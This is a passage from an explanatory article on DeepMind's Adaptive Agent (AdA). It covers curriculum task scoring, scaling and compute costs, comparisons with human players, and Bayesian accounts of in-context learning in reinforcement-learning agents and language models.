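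The team took replay's lead at high trial numbers as a sign that choosing tasks by regret helps agents learn to adapt over longer periods. But there may be a simpler explanation, since replay scored tasks by the last trial of a full episode, while no-op filtering used only single trials. The comparison changed both the use of regret and the trials scored, so it can't show which one mattered.

Later work gives a further reason to doubt the regret-based explanation. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the two scores most often used in this family of methods. In a simulated robot navigation task, neither score reliably picked out the tasks an agent solves only sometimes. The scores correlated more closely with the agent's success rate, so much of the training time went to tasks the agent had already mastered. They proposed a simpler score, *p*(1 − *p*), where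 *p* is the success rate. It is highest when *p* is one half and zero for tasks the agent always or never solves. Training on the highest-scoring tasks beat prioritised level replay in several environments, including the grid worlds of *XLand-MiniGrid*.

They did not examine AdA's score, but it may have a similar weakness, since the Adaptive Agents Team noted that value errors tend to grow as an agent earns more reward. The team tried two alternative scores based on errors in Muesli's model, using 23M-parameter networks and 25 billion steps. One was worse than the original score, and the other matched it after 13 trials but did less well on the first trial.

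Researchers are still looking for better ways to score tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing substitutes for regret miss challenging tasks, and *PACE* (2026) ranks tasks by how much training on them changes the policy's weights. The replay procedure is still used, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). AdA's results are good evidence for selecting tasks rather than drawing them at random, but much weaker evidence for AdA's particular way of ranking them.

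Without a teacher, the 265M-parameter network did much worse than the 23M one after 22 billion steps. With a 23M teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the 265M network clearly beat the 23M one.

The networks with a teacher also benefited from the teacher's own 22 billion steps of training, which their step counts left out. To account for this, the team ran a second experiment that counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's total. They trained a 23M network for 25 billion steps, then used it as the teacher for a new network of the same size. At equal totals, the student still scored much higher than the original network did when it continued training. The gain was largest at the 20th percentile. A third generation improved again, but by less.

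Since teacher and student were the same size, extra capacity can't explain the gain. The team guesses that a network trained from scratch forms poor internal representations while it still performs poorly, and later has trouble losing them. A new network that starts by copying a competent policy avoids that stage. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

**Network size.** The team trained seven networks with between 6M and 265M transformer weights. It made them larger by widening the blocks and kept their number at six, because extra blocks would also have extended the memory. After 75 billion steps, larger networks had higher scores. The gain was greater when they had more trials, and greater on the 20th percentile than on the median, so size helped most with adaptation and with the harder tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law,

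$$1-S\approx C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where *S* is the score, *N* the number of transformer weights, and *C* and α are constants. In other words, each doubling of the network removed about the same proportion of the remaining shortfall.

These results are limited evidence for a scaling law. The networks ranged from 6M to 265M parameters, a factor of 44, though the team describes the range as two to three orders of magnitude. All of them learned from the same 23M-parameter teacher and were still improving when training ended. Larger networks also gained more from a larger pool of tasks, so the slope of the scaling curve depends on the training tasks as well as on network size.

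Comparing networks after the same number of steps favours large ones, which do more computation per step. The team therefore also compared them at an equal total of 2 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, which allowed 97 billion steps for the 6M network, 23 billion for the 57M network and 5 billion for the 265M network. With computation held equal, performance peaked near 57M and fell for larger networks.

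57M may not be the best size in general, despite the peak. The 265M network trained for only 5 billion steps, which left 1 billion after its training with the teacher. Most of its computation also went into playing, since choosing one action took 27 billion operations and learning from one step took 4.4 billion. The team suspected that its chips handled single steps inefficiently, whereas learning processes 80 steps together. When the team counted only the operations used for learning, larger networks still did better, but by less than at equal numbers of steps.

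The team varied the agent's memory length by storing between 100 and 700 activations per block, which in theory let it draw on the last 600 to 4,200 steps. Longer memories raised scores, again most clearly with many trials and at the 20th percentile. They also scored higher at equal computation, even when the computation used for playing was counted.

Longer memory helped even when the shorter memory should have been enough. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet networks with a reach of 4,200 steps did better on them than networks with a reach of 1,800. This is probably because a network that stores 300 activations per block can directly access only the last 300 steps and has to relay anything older from block to block, while one that stores 700 can directly access more than two full trials. To keep improving beyond 13 trials, agents needed longer training episodes as well as longer memory.

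### The training bill

Training the single-player agent took about five weeks on 64 TPUv3 devices, Google's specialised AI hardware, with one week for the teacher and four for AdA. At 7.5 steps per second of game time, AdA's 100 billion steps equal more than 420 years of play. The team's figures for computation per step imply about 2 × 10^21 operations for AdA's playing and learning, not counting the teacher or the extra play needed to score new tasks. AdA was still improving when training stopped.

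The two-player version is larger, with 265M transformer weights and 533M in total, and was trained for 70 billion steps. The five-week figure doesn't apply to it.

*XLand-MiniGrid* notes that five weeks on this hardware is beyond most university laboratories. Even a group that could afford it could not have repeated the work, because DeepMind had not released XLand. Outside researchers have tested some of the same ideas in simpler worlds, but the comparisons between AdA's parts come only from DeepMind's runs.

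## How well it adapted to new tasks, compared with people

The Adaptive Agents Team tested how well the trained agent does on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task and how much it improves with further attempts. The team used the 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator, set in landscapes that AdA had not seen, and 58 tasks that its designers wrote by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. The team replaced any test task that had the same goal and rules as a task in the training pool. This check catches only exact matches, so a test game may still differ from a training game by just one colour.

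The designers chose situations that people grasp easily but that call for very different behavior. In Push, Don't Lift, lifting an object destroys it, so the player has to push the cubes with its body. In Don't Peek, the player earns reward from the start and loses it by looking at any object, so the best plan is to stare at the sky. In Two Doors, the goal object sits behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and a trial is long enough to check only one.

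### How the team scored a task

AdA played each task in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, although no training episode had more than six. A score "with eight trials" is the score on the eighth trial, after seven trials to learn from. Scores vary by chance, so the team ran each combination of task and number of trials 50 times and averaged the results. Averaging cut the largest standard deviation from 0.43 for a single run to 0.06.

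*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains that the team estimated the best achievable reward by fine-tuning an earlier copy of AdA, taken after 40 billion training steps, on the test tasks until it stopped improving. This took less than half a billion steps. The team then divided the rewards on each task by the highest last-trial reward this copy reached on that task.

A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as a version of itself that had practised that very task. The practised version may not play perfectly, so AdA can score above 1. If even the practised version fails at a task, the divisor is close to zero and the score means very little. Reporting the median and 20th percentile instead of the mean keeps a few such tasks from distorting the overall result.

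### Results on the generated tasks

With a single trial, the single-player agent earned some reward on 88% of the 1,000 test tasks. That is a low bar, since one lucky run in 50 is enough to clear it. More trials raised scores across most of the range:

| | One trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The team reports that AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between the first and second trials, and smaller gains continued up to 13 trials, the point at which agents trained on at most six trials stop improving. The harder tasks contributed to this improvement, as the second row of the table shows. On its first attempt, AdA earned at most 4% of what the practised copy could earn on the lowest-scoring fifth of tasks. After 12 attempts, it earned up to 61% on the lowest-scoring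 fifth, and more than a quarter of all tasks were still at 80% or below.

An agent's scores could rise across trials just because it played badly at first. To check this, the team trained a second agent in the same way but with only one trial per episode, so it had no reason to hold back for later trials. AdA's one-trial scores matched this agent's, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse, and its later gains were not due to a poor start.

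### Trying, succeeding and refining

The scores rise with more trials because AdA solves a task more often and faster. The team compared AdA's paths through Wrong Pair Disappears, the task with a hidden dead end, in episodes of different lengths. In the last trial of episodes with one or two trials, AdA was still trying combinations of objects and came across either the solution or the dead end. In the last trial of longer episodes, it collected the right objects by a shorter route and combined them straight away. The team saw the same sequence on many of the hand-written tasks and calls the first stage "hypothesis-driven exploration".

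That phrase is an interpretation that the paths alone can't confirm. AdA scores the same on its first trial whether it has one trial or eight, so it doesn't visibly sacrifice early reward to gather information. It also doesn't always follow this sequence. On the project's website, the team warns that its videos show common patterns rather than what happens in every episode. The team also includes some tasks there that AdA can't solve or hardly improves at.

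In one failure shown on the website, the player can see a yellow cube from its starting point but loses sight of it on the way to a fork. The cube is to the right, but AdA tends to go left, earn nothing, and go left again for several trials. It does much better on a similar task in the same landscape, where the goal is a black cube on the left. AdA seems to have learned a preference for either the left or black cubes in training, and several failed trials are often not enough to overcome it.

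### The human study

To compare the agent with people, DeepMind recruited and paid 100 players from an internal crowdsourcing pool. The players first worked through 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which taught them the mouse and keyboard controls and how XLand's rules work. Each then played the 30 hand-written single-player tasks.

Researchers can't reset a person's memory between episodes, so each player attempted a given task with only one value of *k*, the number of trials (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). The value varied across tasks, so everyone played both short and long episodes. The team also gave each player the tasks in a different order and kept similar tasks apart, to average out the effect of what people learned from one task and used in the next.

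The plan was to run 3,000 episodes, 20 for each pairing of a task with a value of *k*. Technical problems such as dropped connections prevented 3.4% of them, leaving an average of 19.3 per pairing and a minimum of 17.

People and AdA played the same tasks under different conditions:

| | People | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in XLand | 23 tasks | 100 billion steps, over 420 years of play |
| View | 800 by 600 pixels | 96 by 72 pixels |
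| Time to read the goal and rules before a trial | Unlimited | None |
| Memory of earlier test tasks | Kept | Wiped |
| Runs per task and *k* | About 19, by different people | 50, by the same agent |

The median last-trial score across the 30 tasks rose with the number of trials for both AdA and people. On most individual tasks, both improved and AdA's scores rose at least as fast as people's, especially over the first few trials.

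On a few tasks, only people or only AdA succeeded. People could solve Spacer Tool, which requires using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. AdA could solve a version of Small Workstation with every rule visible, which people could not. In that task, eight objects lie on top of a tall plateau, and the player has to trigger five rules, some more than once, without knocking anything over the edge. Because the player can see all the rules, the difficulty is mostly in handling the objects. The team suspects that people failed because of the controls, so a gap in scores can reflect differences in dexterity as much as in learning.

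### What "human timescale" means

The longest human episodes had eight trials of up to 40 seconds each, or at most five minutes and 20 seconds of play. "Human timescale" means that AdA makes much of its improvement within the same few trials and minutes as a person. It doesn't mean that AdA reaches the same scores or learns in the same way.

Others have taken the phrase to mean more. *Deepmind AdA brings foundation models to reinforcement learning*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes the few minutes AdA needs as "human-level". A caption in DeepMind's paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, encouraged this reading by describing AdA as adapting "as effectively and efficiently as humans".

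The study can't support a claim that strong, partly because of lag. The recruits couldn't run XLand on their own computers, so they played over a network. The team placed the servers nearby, but some players still reported occasional delays, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for systematic differences like this, the team rescaled the two curves. In the January 2023 version of the paper, it divided each curve by its own highest score. In the conference version later that year, it also subtracted each curve's lowest score, so that both start from zero. After this, AdA's curve lay above the human one, which the team takes to mean that AdA improves at least as fast as people do.

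Rescaling preserves when a player improved but not by how much. Suppose one player scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 with one, two and three trials, while another scores 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Rescaling turns these scores into 0, 1 and 1 for the first player and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. The first player now looks like the faster learner, although the second gained six times as much. Rescaling also can't correct every effect of lag. A delay that spoils a plan the player has only just worked out flattens the curve as well as lowering it. The slopes on individual tasks don't depend on the rescaling, so they are better evidence for the team's claim.

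The tasks also limit how much the curves for people and AdA can differ. In Three Spheres Jumbled, picking up one of three spheres creates the goal object, and a ten-second trial leaves time to reach only one of them. A perfect player succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. Any player who remembers which spheres it has tried, and is quick enough, follows the same curve. On a task like this, people and AdA improve over the same few trials because each trial allows one guess. Matching that pace is still an achievement, since the transformer that played Alchemy and AdA's plain recurrent variant both failed to adapt in worlds with hidden rules. But it is weaker evidence of general learning speed than the phrase "human timescale" suggests.

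Both AdA and the human players had relevant experience before the tasks began. AdA had trained through centuries of simulated play in this one kind of world. The players had far less practice in it, but they had spent their lives moving around, handling objects and looking for things, and the designers had picked situations that would make sense to them. The study compares how fast AdA and the players improve once a task begins. It doesn't compare how much experience each needed beforehand, which was far greater for AdA.

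AdA also had an advantage over people because the team chose the settings for its best agent by comparing how well candidate agents adapted to the hand-written tasks, although AdA never trained on them. The team didn't use the 1,000 generated tasks to make that choice, so they are a less biased test of AdA, but no people played them.

Human baselines are a problem well beyond this study. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that those used to evaluate foundation models, the large pretrained models that include language models, are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure how people and AI differ. DeepMind did document its players' training, the order of tasks and the number of samples. Its data are good enough to show that both people and AdA improve within a handful of trials, but not to rank them as learners, because of lag, different displays and unlimited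 reading time on one side only.

### Two players

The version of AdA for two-player tasks trained with partners from a growing pool. The pool began with a player that acted at random, and the team added a frozen copy of the agent in training every 500 million steps. The reward favours cooperation only through the players' shared goal.

In the two-player tests, AdA played with a copy of itself. More trials raised its scores on almost 90% of the 1,000 generated tasks. With only a few trials, the copies sometimes explored together and sometimes separately. Once they had found a solution and had trials left, they shortened their paths and split the work.

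The team tested this division of labour on the 216 tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules didn't mention a particular player. It paired AdA with either its copy or a player that acts at random, and gave the random pairing the better of AdA's results from the two starting positions. AdA and its copy did much better, both with one trial and with several. The team concludes that the copies share the work. But a random partner can also do harm, for instance by triggering a dead-end rule that destroys an object AdA needs. Part of the gap may come from this interference rather than from the copy's help, so a partner that stood still would have made a fairer comparison.

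Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly is more convincing, because neither player can solve it alone. An opaque wall separates them, so each sees only its own half of the world. Two of the three starting objects can't move, so the players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. AdA and its copy scored higher on this task with eight trials than with one. They had to work out hidden rules and a joint routine at the same time. DeepMind ran no human comparison on the two-player tasks and didn't report pairing AdA with people, so the results only cover cooperation with a partner that has learned the same habits.

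### Learning from a demonstration

The team also gave AdA a demonstration, similar to the worked example in a language model's prompt, on the 30 single-player hand-written tasks. In the first trial, a teacher agent fine-tuned to do well on the tasks controlled AdA's body. AdA still received its usual inputs, so its memory recorded the trial as though AdA had played it. AdA then took control for the remaining trials.

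AdA had never trained with anyone else's play in its memory. It chose every action itself during training, even while learning from its teacher network.

The demonstrations helped overall. AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one, whatever the number of trials, but it fell short of the teacher's own score, so AdA copied the solution imperfectly. On individual tasks, a demonstration almost never did harm, and whether it helped depended mainly on how much AdA had to remember:

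- On short routes, such as the way to a pyramid on top of a plateau, it helped a great deal.
- On long, winding routes it made no difference.
- Where the solution took one or two rules, AdA usually went straight to the right objects. In the Same Signature task that requires a matching pair of colours, it got a perfect score.
- Where the solution took three or more rules, AdA tended to remember some of them and search for the rest, and scored about the same as without help.

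The team thinks AdA fails on the long routes because the demonstration doesn't fit in its memory. This is plausible, since AdA can directly look up only the last 40 seconds. Halfway through its own 40-second trial, that window includes only the second half of the demonstration. That is enough if AdA keeps pace with the teacher, but if it falls behind, it can no longer directly look up the part it needs next.

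Memory doesn't explain every result. AdA performed perfectly on Irreversible Production after a demonstration, although the solution has three rules, apparently because the objects for the last rule lay close together. In Small Workstation, AdA bumped into objects that the teacher had left alone, which led to situations the demonstration didn't cover. In Antimatter, black and yellow spheres destroy each other on contact, and the goal is to leave no black sphere in view of a yellow one. AdA copied the collisions, but the team didn't see it immediately move on to the subtler step of hiding spheres from each other.

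Showing AdA a demonstration does resemble prompting a language model, but AdA may not need a separate ability to imitate. For AdA, the demonstration works like a first trial that went very well, and training had rewarded it millions of times for repeating whatever worked in an earlier trial. The teacher also probably moved much like AdA, if the teacher began as a copy of it, as the agent used for scoring did.

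Demonstrations by people are a harder test, because people move differently. The team tried them on six tasks and found the same pattern. In the yellow cube task, a single human demonstration was enough to stop AdA from habitually turning left. From the second trial on, it reliably went to the cube, and it scored higher than the person who had given the demonstration. But a successful demonstration didn't help with Transform to Transport, which the fine-tuned teacher had also failed. In that task, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching them destroys them. The player has to turn one into something it can carry, move it, and turn it back. The team suspects that tasks like this are too different from anything in AdA's training for an example to help.

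## The view that it learns the way language models do

The Adaptive Agents Team compared AdA with language models in the paper that introduced it, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team wrote that training had produced "a general in-context learning algorithm". It also called demonstrations "analogous to prompting of large language models", because in both cases an example fills the memory and the network continues from it. The team hoped its method would lead to foundation models that learn from reward instead of collected data.

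Brown and colleagues had already called the whole two-loop process behind GPT-3 meta-learning, though a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), labels the loops the other way round. In both GPT-3 and AdA, size helped more with using the context than with first attempts. Brown and colleagues found that, across 42 benchmarks, larger versions of GPT-3 did better with an instruction alone, but scores rose faster with size when the prompt included examples. AdA's larger networks later showed a similar pattern, gaining most when they had more trials.

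The main argument for the view is mathematical, because two different abilities could still produce the same pattern. Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind made the argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a year before the GPT-3 paper. It applies to any network with a memory that trains on many tasks, whether it predicts or acts. They concluded that training pushes such a network to behave as if it kept a probability for each possible task and updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule.

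### The best predictor for an unknown task

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain the argument with insects in *Meta-learned models of cognition*. A biologist has measured three members of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The average of the three is 14.3 cm. The biologist also knows that the mean lengths of species are spread around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A species averaging 14.3 cm would be unusually large, so part of the excess is probably chance. Combining the measurements with this background knowledge using Bayes' rule gives a prediction of 13.8 cm.

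A network with a memory can be trained to make the prediction. Each training episode uses a new species, drawn at random. The network receives one length after another, and before each one it outputs a probability for every possible value. Its loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the actual next length. Language models train on the same loss, but they predict pieces of text instead of lengths.

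Write *m* for the task, here the species, and $x_{<t}$ for the observations so far. Given those observations, the expected loss on the next one is

$$-\sum_m p(m\mid x_{<t})\sum_x p(x\mid m,x_{<t})\,\log q(x\mid x_{<t}).$$

The network has no access to *m*, so *q* is the same for every task in the sum. The tasks therefore affect the loss only through their average, and the loss is smallest when *q* equals that average:

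$$q^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_m p(m\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid m,x_{<t}).$$

Any other *q* adds a loss equal to the KL divergence between *q*\* and *q*.

This formula, the Bayesian mixture, averages the predictions for every possible task, weighting each by the task's posterior $p(m\mid x_{<t})$, its probability given the evidence. The posterior is proportional to the prior $p(m)$, which is how often the task occurs in training, times the probability of the observations under that task. The posterior changes with every observation, so the prediction adapts while the formula stays the same.

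The training data already follow Bayes' rule, so nobody has to program it into the network. Among training episodes that begin with 16, 12 and 15 cm, large and small species appear, on average, in the proportions that the posterior gives. A network that fits the average continuation of those episodes therefore fits the Bayesian prediction.

### From predicting to acting

An agent such as AdA trains on reward, and its actions affect what it observes next, but the best policy still depends on the hidden task only through the posterior. If *h* is the history so far, that policy takes the action *a* with the highest value of

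$$Q^*(h,a)=\sum_m p(m\mid h)\sum_o p(o\mid m,h,a)\Big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(hao,a')\Big].$$

Here *o* is what the agent observes after the action, including the reward *r*, and *hao* is the history with the action and observation added. The formula adds the next reward to the discounted value of playing as well as possible from then on without being told the task, then averages over the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Researchers call a policy that achieves this value Bayes-optimal.

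Both formulas use the posterior over tasks, and in both cases the memory only needs to hold whatever determines that posterior. The predictor outputs an average weighted by the posterior, and its output doesn't change the data. The agent has to look ahead because its action affects the next observation, which changes the posterior behind every later choice, so an action can be worth taking just for the information it reveals.

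Ortega and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, a network trained to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. The best such network uses the same posterior and picks each action with the probability that the expert would take it, a method called Thompson sampling. But an expert who knows the task never has to look for information, so the network doesn't learn to look for it either. In the 2016 task with eleven arms, the imitator would never pull the eleventh arm, which only shows which arm is the good one. It would earn little more than half as much as the Bayes-optimal policy, which starts with that arm. Language models learn in pretraining to predict what people wrote, so they are closer to the imitator than to AdA.

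### Three spheres, one guess per trial

Three Spheres Jumbled, the test task that allows one guess per trial, is small enough to work through by hand. We can label the spheres A, B and C and assume that each is equally likely to be the one that creates the goal object. Their starting places stay the same throughout the episode.

If the player tries A and nothing happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability of 1/3 by the chance of that failure, which is 0 if A is the right sphere and 1 if B or C is. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 leaves B and C at one half each.

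| Trial | What memory holds | Posterior for A, B, C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A worked | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A failed | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | A failed, B worked | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A and B failed | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Before the episode starts, the chance of success in the second trial is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and in the third trial it is 1. A player without memory has a chance of 1/3 every time, whichever sphere it chooses. Over three trials, memory raises the expected number of successes from one to two.

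A network that only observed the game and predicted which sphere was the right one would output the posterior column. The agent uses the same column to choose, reaching for one of the most probable spheres. It never has to give up reward for information in this task, because the sphere most likely to pay is also a good one to test. The formulas for predictor and agent therefore lead to almost the same behavior here, but to different behavior in the task with eleven arms.

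Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, base a general definition on this gap between playing with and without memory. They consider any set of sequences in which the best policy that can use earlier observations outperforms the best policy limited to the current observation and the time. They propose that training on such sequences produces some kind of in-context learning. Their spectrum starts with storing an item and repeating it later. It continues through matching a verb to a distant subject, working out what "it" refers to, and learning from worked examples in a prompt, and extends to agents that adapt to complex new tasks. They cite AdA as an example of such an agent.

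Lampinen and colleagues concede that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that a model which reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer questions has clearly learned something, and that simpler uses of context are only slightly different. They also warn that in-context learning is not guaranteed to generalise. A program that only counts short sequences of words adapts a little to its context, but not in a way that carries over to interesting new tasks. The definition therefore covers both AdA and GPT-3 without showing that they use the same mechanism.

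### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

The derivation identifies the best possible behavior, but training may not reach it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether it does on 14 families of tasks simple enough for them to compute the optimum. In ten, the network predicted coin tosses, draws with three outcomes, or numbers from a distribution it had to infer. The other four were two-lever bandits, for which the Gittins index gives the best choice.

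Each episode lasted 20 steps. The group trained small recurrent networks. Those for prediction had 32 units per layer and trained for 10 million steps, while those for bandits had 256 units per layer and trained for 100 million. The group repeated the training ten times for each family and compared the networks with the optimum over 500 episodes. For prediction, they added up the KL divergences between the two sets of probabilities. For bandits, they compared the rewards, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten runs differed early in training but behaved alike by the end.

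Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memory states of the trained networks with those of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian predictor of coin tosses needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads both leave it with two heads and one tail. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at first, the predicted chance of heads is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 3/5. The group trained a separate network to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well and preserved the outputs. Translating in the other direction was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the trained network has different memory states for some histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same.

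The evidence from inside the networks is weaker than the evidence from behavior. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' memory states translated well into the Bayesian agent's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a random recurrent network gives almost every history its own state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. A good translation shows that the network's memory contains the counts, but the network may not use them the way the Bayesian agent does.

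Nobody can repeat this test on AdA across XLand, because the optimum is far too hard to compute for most XLand tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team relies on the earlier work for its claim that this kind of training can converge to Bayes-optimal behavior, but AdA was still improving when its training stopped. Training can also settle on a worse procedure than the network is capable of, as it did on the 50-arm bandit in the *RL²* experiments.

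The evidence for language models is mixed. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 learned to predict numbers from examples in its prompt, and it matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression with default priors. When the prompt contained several such tasks in a row, GPT-3 did better on the last than on the first, apparently because its priors had shifted toward that kind of task.

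Other researchers have tested for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. It requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each one is. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in three tosses. The predictor above gives heads a probability of 4/5. Another head would raise this to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 2/3. The weighted average, 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 2/3, is again 4/5. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which language models violated this property and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

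That result counts against treating language models as exact Bayesian reasoners about the task in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that training pushes them toward the Bayesian mixture for their training data. Word order matters a great deal in ordinary text, so even a perfect predictor of text might not ignore the order of a list of coin tosses.

### Where the tasks in ordinary text come from

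DeepMind's generator produced AdA's training tasks as separate units, with clear boundaries between episodes. Nobody divided GPT-3's training text this way. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that a learner can learn to adapt in context from a single endless stream of data. If its memory has a limited number of possible states, it must keep returning to at least one of them. Each stretch of data between visits to that state then works like an episode, and the hidden condition of the source at the start of the stretch works like the task. One drawback they noted is that designers can't easily control what such a system learns to learn.

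*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave a more specific account for text. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a network predicts the rest of a document better if it infers the hidden "concept" behind it. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, the task, which the network can infer in the same way. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset on which both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context. Larger models learned in context better even when their pretraining loss was the same. The experiments also reproduced some quirks of large language models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where prompts with no examples worked better than prompts with a few.

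Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which features of the training data lead to in-context learning. It appeared when items came in bursts instead of being spread evenly, and when the data contained many rare classes. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed between contexts. The two-lever game has the last of these features, and natural language has all three. For example, a surname may be rare overall, appear twenty times in one article, and refer to somebody else in the next. When a few items were very common and most were rare, as with words, the same network could both learn in context and store facts in its weights.

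In these experiments, transformers learned in context but recurrent networks did not. AdA's plain recurrent variant also failed. However, the LSTMs of Xie and colleagues succeeded, as did the recurrent agents of 2016 and those of Mikulik and colleagues. The Bayesian optimum is the same for every architecture, but whether a network gets near it depends on how well its architecture suits the data.

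The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) includes work in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor and generalised to classes of functions that were not in their training. Lampinen and colleagues point to evidence that different forms of in-context learning both cooperate and compete within overlapping parts of the network. Different forms also dominate at different times during training, according to this evidence, so a single formula for the end point of training can't describe how in-context learning develops.

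AdA's results also show that the training data matter. Networks of the same size scored higher when the team drew their tasks from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million. In another experiment, the team kept the number of tasks the same but replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room. Performance then fell as networks grew beyond 42M transformer weights, whereas with varied landscapes it kept improving up to 75M, the largest size in that comparison. The two groups of networks had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

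### Outside the training distribution

The derivation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Even if it holds, the trained network is optimal only on average over the training tasks. If a task makes up one part in a billion of the training distribution, the network can fail at it completely and barely change that average. This may be why AdA can't solve Spacer Tool, which requires moving one object with another, a need the Adaptive Agents Team describes as extremely rare in XLand.

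As an example of a task from outside the distribution, suppose the biologist finds a species whose first three members all measure 40 cm. A predictor that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, with the old prior, predicts 36.1 cm for the fourth. The standard deviation of this prediction is still 2.3 cm, although a species this large should make anyone doubt the prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general feature of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. People are more cautious when they notice that they lack knowledge, and the paper presents changes to the training that make agents more cautious too.

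If the prior gives a task zero probability, no evidence can raise it. Suppose an agent never trained on a task where sphere C was correct. After A and B fail, every task in its prior has probability zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A real network still outputs some action, but the Bayesian account doesn't predict which.

A trained network also differs from the ideal predictor because it has been shaped only by the histories that occurred in training. The insect network has probably never received a length of 40 cm, so it may not predict 36.1 cm or anything near it. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about histories longer than those in training, where the result depends on how the particular network generalises. AdA generalised to some extent, to episodes of up to 13 trials and to demonstrations. Agents that trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, kept adapting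 in episodes of more than half an hour. The Bayesian account predicts neither AdA's success with demonstrations nor its limit at 13 trials.

It can be hard to tell whether a test is outside the training distribution. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, discusses a problem that was new relative to the network's context but of a kind that the outer training had covered. AdA's 1,000 held-out tasks are similar because they came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the account would predict good results on them from a well-trained network.

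## The view that learning from reward produces a different kind of learner

The Bayesian argument compares the best possible predictor with the best possible agent, but the case for a difference starts with how GPT-3 and AdA got their training data. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, and its predictions had no effect on what came next in a document. AdA collected its own data, as *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* emphasises. If AdA had never brought two objects together in training, it couldn't have learned that some pairs vanish when they meet.

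The two kinds of training also give credit to actions differently. In their simplest forms, they change the weights in these directions:

$$\text{prediction: }\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),\qquad \text{reinforcement: }\;\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{\,s-t}r_s\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t).$$

The term with ∇ is the change in the weights that makes the action $a_t$ more probable. In prediction, $a_t$ is the recorded action, and training makes it more probable whatever it led to. In reinforcement learning, $a_t$ is the network's own action, and the size of the change depends on the reward that followed, including reward in later trials.

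Reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to try a first-trial experiment in Wrong Pair Disappears even if it earned nothing in that trial, because the training also counts reward from the cubes it led to in later trials. (AdA's algorithm, Muesli, uses estimated advantages instead of the raw sum of rewards, but these also take later reward into account.) Training by prediction makes the experiment more likely only if the recorded player did the same thing.

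A predictor can therefore learn a way of finding things out if its records show someone doing so. Records of people who already know the answer are more of a problem.

### Observing a choice and making one

Pedro Ortega, who had led the 2019 work on the Bayesian mixture, showed with Kunesch and other colleagues in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that a network that imitates knowledgeable experts can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. Their smallest example has a prize in one of two boxes.

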